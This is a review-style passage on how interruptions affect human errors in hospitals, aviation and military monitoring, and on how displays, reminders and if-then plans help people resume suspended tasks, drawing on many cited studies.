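Participants spent about 10% less time on the emails when interrupted, but this excludes the time they spent answering the supervisor, so it does not mean they finished sooner overall. They also wrote 4 to 7% less, which explains part of the difference. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect to lose time to interruptions work faster to compensate. The faster work came with more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort after only about 20 minutes, and the researchers could not say whether people would keep coping for longer.

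The error count covered slips such as misspellings, so it could have missed wrong answers. Participants also had little to remember, because the unanswered emails were still in the inbox. The experiment supports the claim that people compensate for lost time, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have remembered a task that was out of sight.

Emergency doctors may compensate in the same way, with more at stake. Westbrook, Coiera and colleagues (2010) found that doctors spent less time on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones, after adjusting for the greater chance of interruption during longer tasks. They suggested that doctors might be cutting tasks short to catch up. If so, a timing study would count a less thorough examination of a patient as a success.

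### When the interruption is worth having

In *Work Interrupted* (2003), the management researchers Quintus Jett and Jennifer George argue that organisations should not treat all interruptions as harmful. They distinguish four types. An intrusion is an unexpected visit or call, which takes time but may bring information the person would otherwise have missed. A break can delay a task but gives the person rest or time to think. Distractions, such as background noise, impair demanding work but may make dull work easier to keep up. A discrepancy occurs when people notice that something is not as they expected, which makes them stop and look more carefully.

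An interruption is most clearly useful when it draws attention to a discrepancy. If the controller at Los Angeles had noticed something odd about the aircraft she mistook for Skywest, stopping to check could have prevented the collision. A colleague who points out that a nurse has picked up the wrong drug also interrupts the nurse, and an observer who only counts interruptions would count this one too.

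Cheri Speier, Joseph Valacich and Iris Vessey found a different kind of benefit in *The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making* (1999). In two experiments, interruptions improved people's decisions on simple tasks and made them worse on complex ones. The improvement did not depend on the interruptions containing useful information. One explanation is that people under pressure attend to fewer things, which helps them ignore irrelevant details on a simple task but makes them miss relevant ones on a complex task. The finding gives little reassurance about a job such as choosing a drug, and Westbrook, Raban and colleagues cite these experiments to explain why interrupted doctors made more clinical errors.

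In hospitals, an interruption often benefits a different patient. Emergency doctors regularly have to stop what they are doing to check a new patient's electrocardiogram for signs of a severe heart attack. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* calls this a critical interrupting task. A doctor who insisted on finishing the current job first might make fewer mistakes in it, but a patient who needed immediate treatment would have to wait.

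Safety checks can also interrupt people. When a hospital requires two nurses to verify a drug, the nurse giving it has to call a colleague away from other work. Johnson, Sanchez and colleagues found in *The impact of interruptions on medication errors in hospitals* (2017) that nurses were interrupted most often by other nurses. They recommend systems that need fewer joint checks. This would reduce interruptions, but it would also give a second person fewer chances to notice a mistake.

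Sanderson and Grundgeiger describe a study in which Rivera observed and interviewed nurses in a neurosurgical intensive care unit. The nurses considered factors such as the consequences for the patient when deciding whether to interrupt a colleague. But Johnson and colleagues found that interruptions often had nothing to do with patient care, so nurses' discretion evidently does not prevent all unnecessary interruptions.

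These studies give good reasons not to ban interruptions, but they do not count the errors that useful interruptions prevent. There is therefore even less evidence that interruptions are beneficial overall than that they are harmful overall.

### Trials of vests, signs and quiet areas

Since 1981, the "sterile cockpit rule" has barred American airline crews from non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. Hospitals began to copy the idea about two decades later. Nurses giving drugs wore vests or tabards with a written request not to interrupt them, and managers put up signs, marked out quiet zones or asked other staff to take telephone calls.

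Raban and Westbrook (2013) reviewed ten such schemes in *Are interventions to reduce interruptions and errors during medication administration effective?* and found no study that measured both an intervention group and a control group before and after the change. Three studies reported fewer drug errors, but the hospitals had made other safety improvements at the same time. McMullan, Raban and Westbrook (2021) extended the review to 28 studies in *Reducing interruptions during medication prescribing, preparation and administration*, and 24 of these had no control group. Almost all the studies that measured interruptions reported a decrease, but most of the observers were nurses from the hospitals being studied, who may have hoped the scheme would work.

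A Dutch study by Verweij and colleagues shows how much study design matters. They observed 313 drug administrations before and after nurses began wearing tabards and reported 66% fewer errors. Berdot and colleagues point out that the most common errors were not checking the patient's identity, giving a drug at the wrong time and recording it wrongly. Nurses who know that someone is watching may well check identities more carefully, whether or not they wear a tabard.

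Three trials randomly assigned wards or hospital units to groups. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017) tested vests together with workshops, staff education, patient information and posters. In another Australian trial, nurses took a 20-minute online course on handling interruptions. The French study tested vests and posters.

| Trial | Size | Interruptions | Drug errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verweij and colleagues, tabards | No control group | Down 75% | Down 66% |
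| Westbrook, Li and colleagues, vests and education | 8 wards | From 50 to 34 per 100 doses; from 51 to 53 in control wards | Not measured |
| Australian online course | 8 wards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Berdot and colleagues, vests and posters | 29 units | From 13.4% to 15.0% of doses; from 23.8% to 20.8% in control units | From 4.9% to 7.1% of doses; from 6.4% to 6.2% in control units |

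The figures from Westbrook, Li and colleagues cover only interruptions unrelated to the drugs. In the French trial, neither difference between the groups was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start of the trial. Nurses wore the vest for 90% of the doses, so refusal to wear it does not explain the result. But because the vest did not reduce interruptions, the trial can't show whether reducing them would have prevented errors.

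Even a successful scheme might prevent very few errors. If each interruption really does raise clinical errors by 12.7%, as in the 2010 ward study, removing 16 interruptions per 100 doses would prevent about 2% of errors, lowering a rate of 25% to about 24.5%. A trial would need more than 100,000 doses in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Berdot and colleagues observed about 6,000 doses after the vests came in. They had planned their trial to detect a fall of 45%, a figure they took from a study of barcode scanning.

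*Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' bundled intervention*, a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning, advises weighing the intervention's likely benefit against its cost, whether staff will accept it, and other ways of preventing errors.

Nurses in the trial by Westbrook, Li and colleagues complained that the vests meant to prevent interruptions were hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% wanted the scheme to become hospital policy. In France, 27 of the 29 nurses who completed a survey thought that interruptions led to drug errors, but 16 thought the vest was not useful and 8 thought it made people interrupt them more.

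Vests may also deter patients who need a nurse. A British hospital dropped them in 2011 after press reports that patients were being told not to "bother" nurses, although Raban and Westbrook report that the decision alarmed many nurses. In an Italian study by Palese and colleagues, patients said that the tabards inhibited them from speaking to nurses about urgent matters. After another Italian hospital introduced red tabards, a separate preparation room and staff education, patients interrupted nurses less often, but other staff interrupted them more often.

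More recent work has not changed the overall conclusion much. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2025), a systematic review, includes a study by Mortaro and colleagues in which a combination of measures reduced interruptions from 17.3 to 9.1 per drug round. It also includes a trial in which recall cards and chart checks at the change of shift did not significantly reduce the number of doses nurses left out.

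### What divides the positions

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an interruption. Of the 29 articles that McMullan and colleagues reviewed, only 17 defined the term. Sanderson and Grundgeiger define an interruption as an event that makes a person leave a task completely for a time and then return to it. They call the event a distraction if the person keeps working while answering a question. Taken literally, their definition of an interruption excludes cases where the person never resumes the task, which could be the most serious failure.

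A study that combined interruptions with multitasking would blur the results for both. The two often occur together. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* (2025) reports that nurses giving drugs frequently carried on with the primary task while dealing with the interrupting one. In the 2018 emergency-department study, doctors who multitasked made 1.86 times as many procedural errors but not significantly more clinical errors, the reverse of the result for interruptions.

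Researchers also usually score only the primary task. If a nurse leaves a drug trolley to stop a patient from falling and then gives a dose late, the observer records an interruption and an error but not the prevented fall. Westbrook, Li and colleagues found that few interruptions concerned the drugs the nurse was giving. That suggests hospitals could remove many interruptions, but one unrelated to the drugs may still be important to someone else.

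The errors vary widely in seriousness. In the 2010 ward study, nurses departed from procedure in about three-quarters of doses, and most of those patients cannot have been harmed. Clinical errors occurred in 25% of doses in that study, 3.6% in the study by Johnson and colleagues, and between 5 and 7% in the French trial. Differing definitions explain part of this variation. Raban and Westbrook give a dose at the wrong time as an example of a clinical error, whereas Berdot and colleagues excluded timing errors because they considered them hard to observe and relatively unimportant. Interruptions inherently delay doses, so a study that counts late doses as errors is more likely to find that interruptions cause errors.

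Workload is the hardest confounder to rule out. A nurse with several very ill patients will probably have more interruptions and make more errors, even if the interruptions don't cause the errors. A complicated drug takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for interruptions and more opportunities for mistakes. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues measured how crowded the emergency department was and found that crowding made little difference to their estimates. But crowding is only a rough guide to how difficult a particular prescription was.

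On this evidence, interruptions can cause errors, particularly in demanding tasks, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many patients they harm. It makes more sense for hospitals to remove specific unnecessary interruptions than to discourage all interruptions. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, whose results support the case for harm, reach a similar conclusion, warning that blanket measures are likely to be ineffective and sometimes unsafe. They suggest making information easier to find, so that staff need to ask for it less often, and giving clinicians somewhere quieter to do their most demanding work.

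### Studies that could settle more of it

A simulator experiment could separate the benefit of an interruption from its harm. Experienced nurses would treat several simulated patients while actors interrupted them, sometimes with trivial questions and sometimes with news that changed what the nurses should do. Researchers would score every patient's care and include a condition in which the news never arrived. Sanderson and Grundgeiger favour letting participants decide when to respond, as they can at work, because forcing an immediate switch removes the methods clinicians normally use to cope.

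On real wards, researchers could reduce confounding by workload by comparing the same nurse giving the same kind of drug with and without an interruption. A randomised trial would be more convincing, but it would need an intervention that reliably reduces interruptions and enough wards to detect a small change in serious errors. Reviewers who didn't know which wards had the intervention would have to judge the errors.

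Observers could make a simpler improvement to the studies they already run. For each interrupted task, they could record whether the person returned to it, how long that took and whether they resumed at the right step. At the end of the session, they could ask why the person had left any task unfinished.

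## Displays and alerts that help people resume

People who return to an unfinished task may remember what they meant to do and still do the wrong thing, because the situation changed while they were away. Researchers have built displays that record such changes and tested them mostly in military simulations. Others have tested similar aids for programmers, whose work is usually much as they left it.

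### Why remembering the goal is not enough

*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) divides recovery from an interruption into four stages. People prepare before they leave, if they have warning. When they return, they retrieve the goal and the step they had reached, then find out what has changed, and finally work out what the changes mean and how to respond. A pause before an interruption, or a cursor that marks the old place, helps only with the first two stages.

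People looking for changes unaided have to compare what they see with what they remember, and they remember few details of a busy scene. When a blank screen separates two pictures that differ in one prominent object, viewers need surprising time and effort to spot the difference, an effect called change blindness. On a radar map, they also have to work out which of many similar symbols they were watching before. A cue to the old goal doesn't help with this, and it may draw attention to an aircraft that no longer matters.

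### Replay and a table of changes

One way to help people resume a task is to replay what they missed. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, compared replay with other aids. Their 35 participants watched a map of about 50 aircraft around a ship and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft coming within 50 miles or suddenly descending. Each person completed three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 such changes each. The map disappeared five times per scenario, for 30 seconds or 2 minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. Each of five groups had a different display.

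| Aid | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The map showed only the current situation | 23 seconds to report a change that happened during an interruption |
| Plain replay | A button replayed events since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | 32 seconds, with only half the changes reported |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles and a sound marked each change during the replay | Fewer misses than with no aid or plain replay |
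| Markers on the live map | The triangles stayed until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but more errors than with any other display |
| Change table | A list gave the time, aircraft and type of each change, and selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map | 10 seconds, no misses and the fewest errors |

Across all changes, people with the table responded 57% faster than people with no aid. The markers on the live map showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people often guessed. People missed more changes when the same markers were inside a replay, because they saw them only when they asked for one.

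Plain replay took more time than it saved. A two-minute interruption took only 6 seconds to watch at 20 times normal speed, but viewers still had to spot the changes themselves at that speed. The replay always ran up to the present, so it grew longer the later they pressed the button, and it drew their attention away from the live map. About half the changes were also easy to infer without a replay, since an aircraft slightly inside a range ring on the map had probably just crossed it.

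Participants nevertheless used plain replay more than 30 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and they used it as often in the last scenario as in the first. Frequent use of an aid is therefore poor evidence that it works.

The table was tested under ideal conditions. The software listed exactly the changes that participants had to report, and reporting them was the only task. Each row turned grey once the participant had dealt with it, so the table also served as a to-do list. The result shows how much a correct and relevant list can help, but at work somebody has to define which changes are significant, and people have other tasks besides looking for them.

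### Recovery aids for operators of unmanned aircraft

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) thought replay might work better if it highlighted events and let people choose what to watch. They built a timeline with a bookmark icon for each event. In one version, clicking a bookmark showed the map as it was at that moment. Another version could also play a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

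Nine students, some with a timeline and some without, each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft for 35 minutes. They left six times to spend about two minutes on a task in the next room. After some interruptions only one response made sense, but after others the best choice depended on what had happened while they were away. For example, a danger zone moving south had reached an aircraft's route, so it was better for the aircraft to pass north of it. Someone who saw only the current map would not know which way the zone was moving.

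Students with a timeline noticed 90% of events, compared with 75% for those without one, but their recovery times did not differ significantly. Scott and colleagues report that the aids made simple decisions significantly more accurate, but their p-value of 0.102 is above even the lenient threshold of 0.1 they had chosen. The study had nine participants, so all these differences are only suggestive.

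After complex changes, students tended to recover faster with bookmarks alone than with the animated replay, probably because they could jump between events without watching what happened in between. After simple changes, the timeline seemed to slow them down. Several students found it cluttered. The students relied on the bookmarks for threats and targets, but used the bookmarks for their own aircraft's status mainly to complete a report for the researchers.

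A supervisor of several operators has even more to catch up on. In *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008), 12 participants played a commander whose team used unmanned aircraft to protect a convoy. The main displays were on the wall, and some participants also had an event timeline on a tablet. Each participant left three times, for a minute each time, but technical problems and unexpected behaviour made the data from the third interruption unusable.

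The timeline had no significant effect on recovery time, decision accuracy or convoy safety because only two people had used it, according to the computer logs. Participants found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the wall. Many compared the map with their memory of it, and six also noted the time when they left so that they could look for later messages when they returned.

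Scott and colleagues then began redesigning the tool. Three of them, Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), later tested an interactive timeline on a peripheral display in a similar simulation, and report in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* that it helped people recover faster and more accurately. A timeline can therefore help supervisors, and the earlier failure probably had more to do with the design and the small sample than with the idea.

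### When an aid gets in the way

People doing several jobs at once may do worse with an aid. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) had 62 students defend a simulated ship. The students classified aircraft as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fired missiles at them. In half of the four-minute scenarios, a 24-second interruption replaced the display with questions about the mission. One group had no aid, another had a table of changes, and the third had a display showing when each aircraft would reach the ship.

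Students with no aid took 2.15 seconds to make their first action after an interruption, compared with 2.57 seconds with the table and 2.95 with the arrival-time display. Students with the arrival-time display also destroyed hostile aircraft significantly later than those with no aid. Those with the table tended to be later too, but the difference was not statistically significant. These effects on defence did not depend on whether there had been an interruption, so the aids apparently made the whole task harder.

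The students spent less than 7% of the first three seconds looking at the aids, so they could not have lost much time reading them. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that just deciding whether to look at an aid takes attention. Students with no aid moved their eyes between more parts of the screen after an interruption, which may have helped them regain their understanding of the situation.

However, the researchers ensured that no aircraft became hostile during an interruption or in the 20 seconds before or after it. They did this to separate the effect of broken concentration from the effect of missing an important event. The aids therefore had no new threat to reveal when the students returned, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of having an aid on the screen but left out much of its potential benefit.

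This helps reconcile the result with the earlier change table's success. St. John and colleagues gave a list of significant changes to people whose only task was to report them, while Hodgetts and colleagues gave busy people a list of all changes, important or not. A change table seems most likely to be worth the display space when people may have missed something important and the table leaves out most unimportant changes.

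### What programmers do when they return

Programmers returning to their code may need a record of their own actions more than one of outside events. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions of work by 85 programmers. They counted any break of 15 minutes or more as the end of a session, and measured the edit lag, the time from the start of a session to the first edit. Among the 5,175 sessions that lasted at least a minute and included an edit, programmers made the first edit within a minute in only 10% and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

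These times are far longer than the resumption lags in laboratory experiments, but they measure something different. The recordings don't show why programmers stopped or whether they returned to the same task. A programmer who spent 40 minutes tracing a fault before changing a line may have resumed work immediately. Parnin and Rugaber therefore treat their figures as upper limits on the time programmers spend recovering.

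In more detailed recordings of 12 programmers at one company, the programmers began editing without looking at any other part of the program in 7.5% of sessions. In another 10% or so, they looked elsewhere and then made their first change in the method (a small named unit of code) that they had last edited. In the remaining 83%, they made their first change somewhere else. Programmers may prefer to stop after finishing a step, and the next step is often in a different place. An aid that only reopens the last method would therefore leave them with more searching to do in most sessions.

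Parnin and Rugaber proposed several aids, including highlighted code changes and an instant replay of past work. In *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure* (2012), they complain that development tools still ignore the structure and limits of human memory.

In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. They then ran a laboratory experiment comparing notes with two automatic records of the programmer's activity. One summarised the activity as a set of names from the program, and the other showed snippets of code in chronological order. Programmers with either record were twice as likely to complete their tasks as those who had only notes.

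The programmers strongly preferred the snippets, although both records worked about equally well. The experiment can't show whether they liked the code itself or the chronological order, because the two records differed in both. The results do show that an automatic record can make up for what people fail to write down before they leave.

### What an aid restores, and when

| What the aid restores | Example | When it is not enough |
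|---|---|---|
| The place | A cursor left where the person stopped | The next step is somewhere else |
| The goal | A note about the purpose of the work | The situation has changed and the goal may no longer apply |
| The history of changes | A change table, timeline or replay | The list is long or mostly irrelevant |
| The next action | A note that says what to do next | Events have made the planned action wrong |

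None of these experiments compared all four kinds of aid in the same task. A reminder of the next action is probably the quickest aid to use when nothing has changed, but it is risky when something has. An operator who noted "pass south of the danger zone" before leaving could follow that note into the zone's path. In a changing situation, it makes sense to check the history before deciding whether the old plan still works.

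Labonté, Tremblay and Vachon (2016) observe in *Effects of a Warning on Interruption Recovery in Dynamic Settings* that most aids for situations that keep changing act after the interruption. This timing suits a record of changes, because the record can't be complete until the person returns.

Researchers disagree about what people should see just after an interruption. St. John and Smallman describe an experiment on supervising a mission in which putting new messages on the map immediately worked better than waiting for people to select them. Older messages stayed hidden until someone asked for them. St. John and Smallman suggest that extra clutter may be acceptable just after an interruption, when catching up is the main job. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that designers could instead remove their aids at this point, when the workload is highest, and bring them back gradually.

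Neither suggestion is right for every task. Hiding a change table just after an interruption defeats the table's purpose if a new threat may have appeared, but a full list of trivial changes would slow people down when they have the least time to spare. A short list of important new events is a reasonable compromise, provided the software can identify them.

### The costs of alerts

An alert can draw someone's attention to a change sooner than a list can, but it may interrupt other work. St. John and Smallman criticise pop-up messages that cover part of the map and reveal little until the person selects them. Less obtrusive alerts have drawbacks too. In an earlier experiment they describe, people took 29% longer to find critical changes when the display circled every changed aircraft than when they had a change table. The circles didn't show which changes were most urgent, so people had no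 obvious place to start.

*False alarms* make people stop and check when they don't need to. If software flags all 5 important changes in an hour but also flags 45 unimportant ones, nine out of ten checks are wasted. Alerts about real but trivial events have much the same effect. St. John and Smallman found even a small email notification very distracting, probably because most of the emails were unimportant.

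Repeated alerts of this kind could also lead to *habituation*, in which people respond less to a signal as they become used to it. Hodgetts and colleagues point out that people have little reason to consult a table full of irrelevant changes. But none of these simulations tested habituation, and participants used the aids for little more than an hour, whereas people at work might use them for months or years.

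*Reliance* is a risk even when an aid is usually right. People who expect the software to report every change may stop looking for themselves, much as the airline pilots often waited for a chime before calling out their altitude. An empty list could mean either that nothing has happened or that the software has missed something. As with the silent take-off warnings, people may not discover the failure until they need the alert. To measure the risk of reliance, researchers would have to leave important changes out of the table and see whether people still noticed them.

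Displays can limit the harm by fading less important items instead of adding alerts for important ones. St. John and Smallman describe software that used simple rules to rate how threatening each aircraft was, then faded the symbols of those it rated lowest. Performance in the air-defence task improved substantially. The faded aircraft stayed on the map, so an operator could still notice one that the software had rated too low.

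## What operators can do to protect a deferred intention

Operators rely on others to design and install displays and alerts, but they can also protect a suspended task themselves, often in a few seconds. Psychologists have published plenty of advice on how to do this, most of it extrapolated from laboratory findings. In 2010, Dismukes could point to only a few studies that had tested such measures. In a later review, Dismukes (2012) listed the main measures but cautioned that most still had not been validated in everyday settings.

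| When | What to do | Why it should help | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before leaving | Finish the current step, or ask the interrupter to wait | Less remains to be remembered | Laboratory for finishing a step, expert advice for asking |
| Before leaving | Pause and say what remains to be done | An implicit intention becomes explicit | Laboratory |
| Before leaving | Tie the return to a cue | The cue can bring the intention back | Laboratory, with mixed results |
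| While away | Leave an object or marker | It can prompt someone who has forgotten | Laboratory |
| Afterwards | Pause and ask what is unfinished | The question acts as a prompt | Laboratory |
| Afterwards | Restart a checklist from a known point | Nobody has to remember the last step | Expert advice |
| At any time | Keep a list and search memory now and then | Both create extra occasions to remember | Expert advice |

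None of these personal measures earns the highest grade, a successful test in working operators.

### Before turning to the interruption

The surest protection is to do the task immediately. Dismukes reports that McDaniel and Einstein's first recommendation is to do this with very important intentions if at all possible. When a job is too long to finish immediately, the worker can at least finish the current step before switching. Dismukes cites studies in which people found it easier to switch after completing part of a task than in the middle of it. The interrupter then has to wait, which is reasonable for a request for ground power but not for an emergency.

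A pause of a few seconds also helps, as the quiz experiment showed, because people's intentions are often vague. In the diary study of everyday intentions, Dismukes reports that for 40 of the 69 intentions, people had either assumed they would remember or made only a "mental note". They remembered more often when they had planned in more detail (a correlation of 0.34). But they also planned important intentions more carefully, so planning may not fully explain why they remembered more often.

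Operators can protect a deferred intention by stating the unfinished step and when they will do it, rather than saying only "I'll finish that later." The aircraft technician could have said, "The pin is still in. When I unplug the ground power, I go straight back to the nose gear." Unplugging the cable is a suitable cue because it is a single physical event that the technician was bound to encounter at the right time.

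### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan of this kind an implementation intention. It has the form "If X happens, I will do Y". Deciding on X in advance should strengthen its link with Y, so that Y comes to mind without effort when X happens. A plan may also make the intention seem more important, so the person watches for X more closely.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of d = 0.65, meaning that the averages of people with and without a plan differed by 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of people with a plan do better than the average person without one. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind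 of outcome. The effects were larger when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and were highly motivated.

These tests cover goals such as healthy eating, which people can fail to reach without forgetting anything. How researchers measure success also matters. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an analysis of health behaviour in which effects ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 on objective measures and from 0.19 to 0.77 on participants' own reports.

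Chen and colleagues' meta-analysis of prospective memory is more relevant to operators. It found that implementation intentions had an effect of 0.45 in younger adults and 0.68 in older ones, as reported in *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* (Koo, Neumann and colleagues, 2022). *Improving children's ability to remember intentions* reports that, in young adults, saying and picturing the plan worked better than doing either alone.

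Some of this benefit may come from rehearsal rather than from the if-then wording. Koo and colleagues asked 107 people to judge sentences and to press a key whenever a red border appeared. One group spoke, wrote and memorised an if-then plan and pictured carrying it out. The other group rehearsed a plain instruction just as often and pictured a walk on a beach. Young adults with the plan responded to 88% of the borders, compared with 87% for those without it. Older adults responded to 62% with the plan and 51% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The young adults had little room to improve and the sample was smaller than the researchers had planned, so a modest benefit remains possible.

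If-then plans may also do more to help people act promptly than to help them remember. In *Implementation intentions speed up young adults' responses to prospective memory targets*, Szarras-Kudzia and Niedźwieńska (2022) asked 92 people to photograph their receipts for a week. An if-then plan made people photograph a receipt sooner after getting it, but it did not increase the proportion of receipts they remembered.

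Einstein and colleagues (2003) had participants keep an intention in mind over brief delays in demanding conditions. The participants forgot rapidly, and neither rehearsal nor if-then plans reduced the forgetting. Someone who has to leave a task in a hurry should therefore not rely on a plan alone.

### Leaving a reminder in the way

Operators can use an object or a note to remind them of an intention, so that they can think about something else in the meantime. Psychologists call this offloading. Dismukes recommends reminders that physically get in the way of carrying on. Pilots who suspend a checklist sometimes put it between the throttle levers, so that they can't advance the throttles for take-off without seeing it. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works, but in the laboratory even a small blue dot on the screen offset the harm from interruptions.

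A reminder should be somewhere the person is certain to come across it at the right moment, and preferably not in view for days beforehand. Dismukes describes a friend who put a book bag against the door she normally used, then left by another door without it. Dismukes also stuck a note on a computer screen as a reminder to leave the machine running on Tuesday, but by then the note had become so familiar that Dismukes switched the computer off as usual.

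Studies of patients give some idea of how much reminders can help. Automated telephone messages have improved appointment keeping. In an experiment by Vedhara and colleagues, older patients had to press a key once in each of 20 rounds of a task. A sound, with or without a visual signal, substantially reduced how often they forgot to press it, but not how often they pressed it more than once in a round. Park and colleagues found that only one in three of the pill organisers they studied seemed to help arthritis patients take their medicine as prescribed.

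A good reminder also shows whether the action has been done, as an empty compartment in a pill organiser does. A note left up after the job is finished could lead someone to do it twice. In *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2023) warn of a similar risk with if-then plans, because the cue may trigger the action again after the person has completed it.

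### Before starting the next task

Dismukes and Nowinski recommend a second pause, after completing any task, to ask which task should come next, since it may not be the most conspicuous one. The question supplies the prompt that a deferred intention otherwise lacks. A long pause at this point helped in the quiz experiment, but the software imposed it. At work, people have to remember to pause, so it makes sense to attach the question to something they already do, such as hanging up the telephone.

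A person who returns to a checklist has to decide where to restart, and memory of the last step is unreliable. The New Zealand article *Go Back Three Steps* recommends backing up three steps. If the list is short, starting again from the first item is safer still.

Going back takes little effort when the steps are checks, but repeating an action can be dangerous. The pharmacy technician could not safely have added the last three ingredients again just to be sure. In such work, the person needs physical evidence of progress, such as a row of used vials. Without it, they may have to start again with a new bag.

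Lists and periodic searches of memory are more useful for longer delays, but people have to remember to use them. Dismukes points out that someone who checks a calendar after each task will miss an appointment if a task overruns. A count can be simpler than a list. A shopper who came for five things and has four knows that one is missing, and a technician could count locking pins the same way.

Thinking about an intention during the delay may also strengthen it. In the diary study, people reported that the intention had come to mind beforehand in 59% of successes and 33% of failures. This doesn't prove that deliberate searches help, because some intentions may be more memorable than others.

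For interleaved tasks, Dismukes suggests deciding in advance how many steps of one task to do before checking another. For example, a first officer might make a few entries in the flight computer and then look up at the taxiway. Dismukes found little if any research on how to support people who have to keep switching between tasks.

### Whether people keep using the habits

People who have learned a technique may not think of it when they are busy and need it, just as the students studied by Finstad and colleagues did not use their breaks to remind themselves. Dismukes and Nowinski were testing experimentally whether people could apply both pauses after only general instructions, without being reminded each time, but their chapter gives no results.

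Koo and colleagues tested their participants again a week later. At the end of the first session, the researchers had suggested that people try the technique in everyday life if they found it useful, but they did not prompt anyone to use it in the second session. Participants again watched for red borders, this time around strings of letters. They also priced recipe ingredients while remembering to bookmark certain recipes and unlock a tablet at set times. Those who had learned if-then plans did not do significantly better on any of these tasks. The plans had not clearly helped in the first session either, so this result is weak evidence about whether an effective habit would last.

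The closest test among working operators is the trial of an online course for nurses. The course made no significant difference to interruptions or drug errors. Longer training with practice might work better, but researchers would need to observe trainees weeks or months later to find out.

### An example: flaps and a slushy taxiway

Suppose captains at an airline always call for flaps after the engine-start checklist, before the aircraft moves. One day there is freezing slush on the taxiway, and the wheels could throw it onto extended flaps, so the captain decides to leave the flaps up until the end of the taxi.

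"At the end of the taxi" is a poor cue. Dismukes notes that by then the crew will be busy with the last preparations for take-off and may not consciously think of themselves as having reached it. They could protect the task as follows:

1. The captain says, "Flaps are up because of slush, and the taxi checklist is not done." The first officer repeats it.
2. They agree on a plan: "When we reach the runway holding line, we stop and set the flaps before we accept a clearance."
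3. The first officer puts the taxi checklist between the throttle levers.
4. At the line, the captain calls for flaps and the first officer sets them. Both look at the gauge, then read the checklist from the first item.

The plan gives the crew a definite place to act, and the checklist between the levers is there in case they forget the plan. Agreeing to stop also protects them from being rushed. At Dallas, the controller unexpectedly told the crew to move ahead of other aircraft and cleared them for take-off 30 seconds later. Reading the whole checklist covers the other items, such as the trim, which the Birmingham crew forgot while remembering their flaps.

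The plan still has weaknesses. The captain also uses the throttles while taxiing and may get used to seeing the checklist there. A runway change could add work just as the aircraft approaches the line. Nobody has tested this combination, but Dismukes advises combining techniques because no single one is certain to work.

### When nobody knows that a step is missing

Personal discipline is a weak defence against forgetting a step that nobody is thinking about. *It's Human Nature!* (Loukopoulos, 2004) analyses an incident in which a captain decided to taxi on one engine and, because the routine had changed, omitted the call for flaps. The crew remembered to start the second engine, which they had deliberately postponed. They then ran the taxi checklist while watching the weather and passed the flaps item without checking it. The take-off warning alerted them to the omission.

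The crew had never decided to postpone setting the flaps, so they had no reason to make a plan or leave a reminder. Loukopoulos writes that even when pilots knowingly postpone a habitual step, they often leave no reminder because they assume they couldn't forget it. Dismukes finds that pilots typically end their reports of such lapses by promising to be more vigilant, but that promise gives them nothing specific to do on the next flight.

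A habit tied to a fixed event can catch a mistake that nobody suspects. A crew who look at the flap gauge before entering every runway can notice that the flaps aren't set, whether or not they remember how the omission arose. But such checks also become less effective with repetition, as when crews answer checklist items by rote. Loukopoulos suggests this happens because the items are almost always correctly set. The risk of rote checking is a good reason to combine habits with a second person's check and a warning that works even when both pilots have forgotten.

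### What employers can change

Employers can keep other demands away from critical work. The sterile cockpit rule does this for taxi, take-off and landing, and for other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. It does not cover preparation at the gate, where interruptions are frequent, and it can't stop a controller from changing the runway. It also works only if crews follow it, as the Dallas crew's long conversation with a flight attendant showed. Hospital "do not interrupt" schemes have had mixed results, so managers should check that a protected phase reduces interruptions.

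Moving the vulnerable step may be more reliable. Dismukes recommends starting checklists when workload is fairly low and tying critical tasks to specific, conspicuous events. For example, setting the flaps right after engine start is better than setting them during the taxi. An airline could write a fixed alternative for slushy days into its procedures, so that each crew does not have to invent one.

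There is some evidence from working teams that checklists help. Dismukes cites a study by Haynes and colleagues in which complications after surgery fell from 11% to 7% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% when hospitals introduced surgical checklists. The study did not report which errors had become less common, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from fewer forgotten steps.

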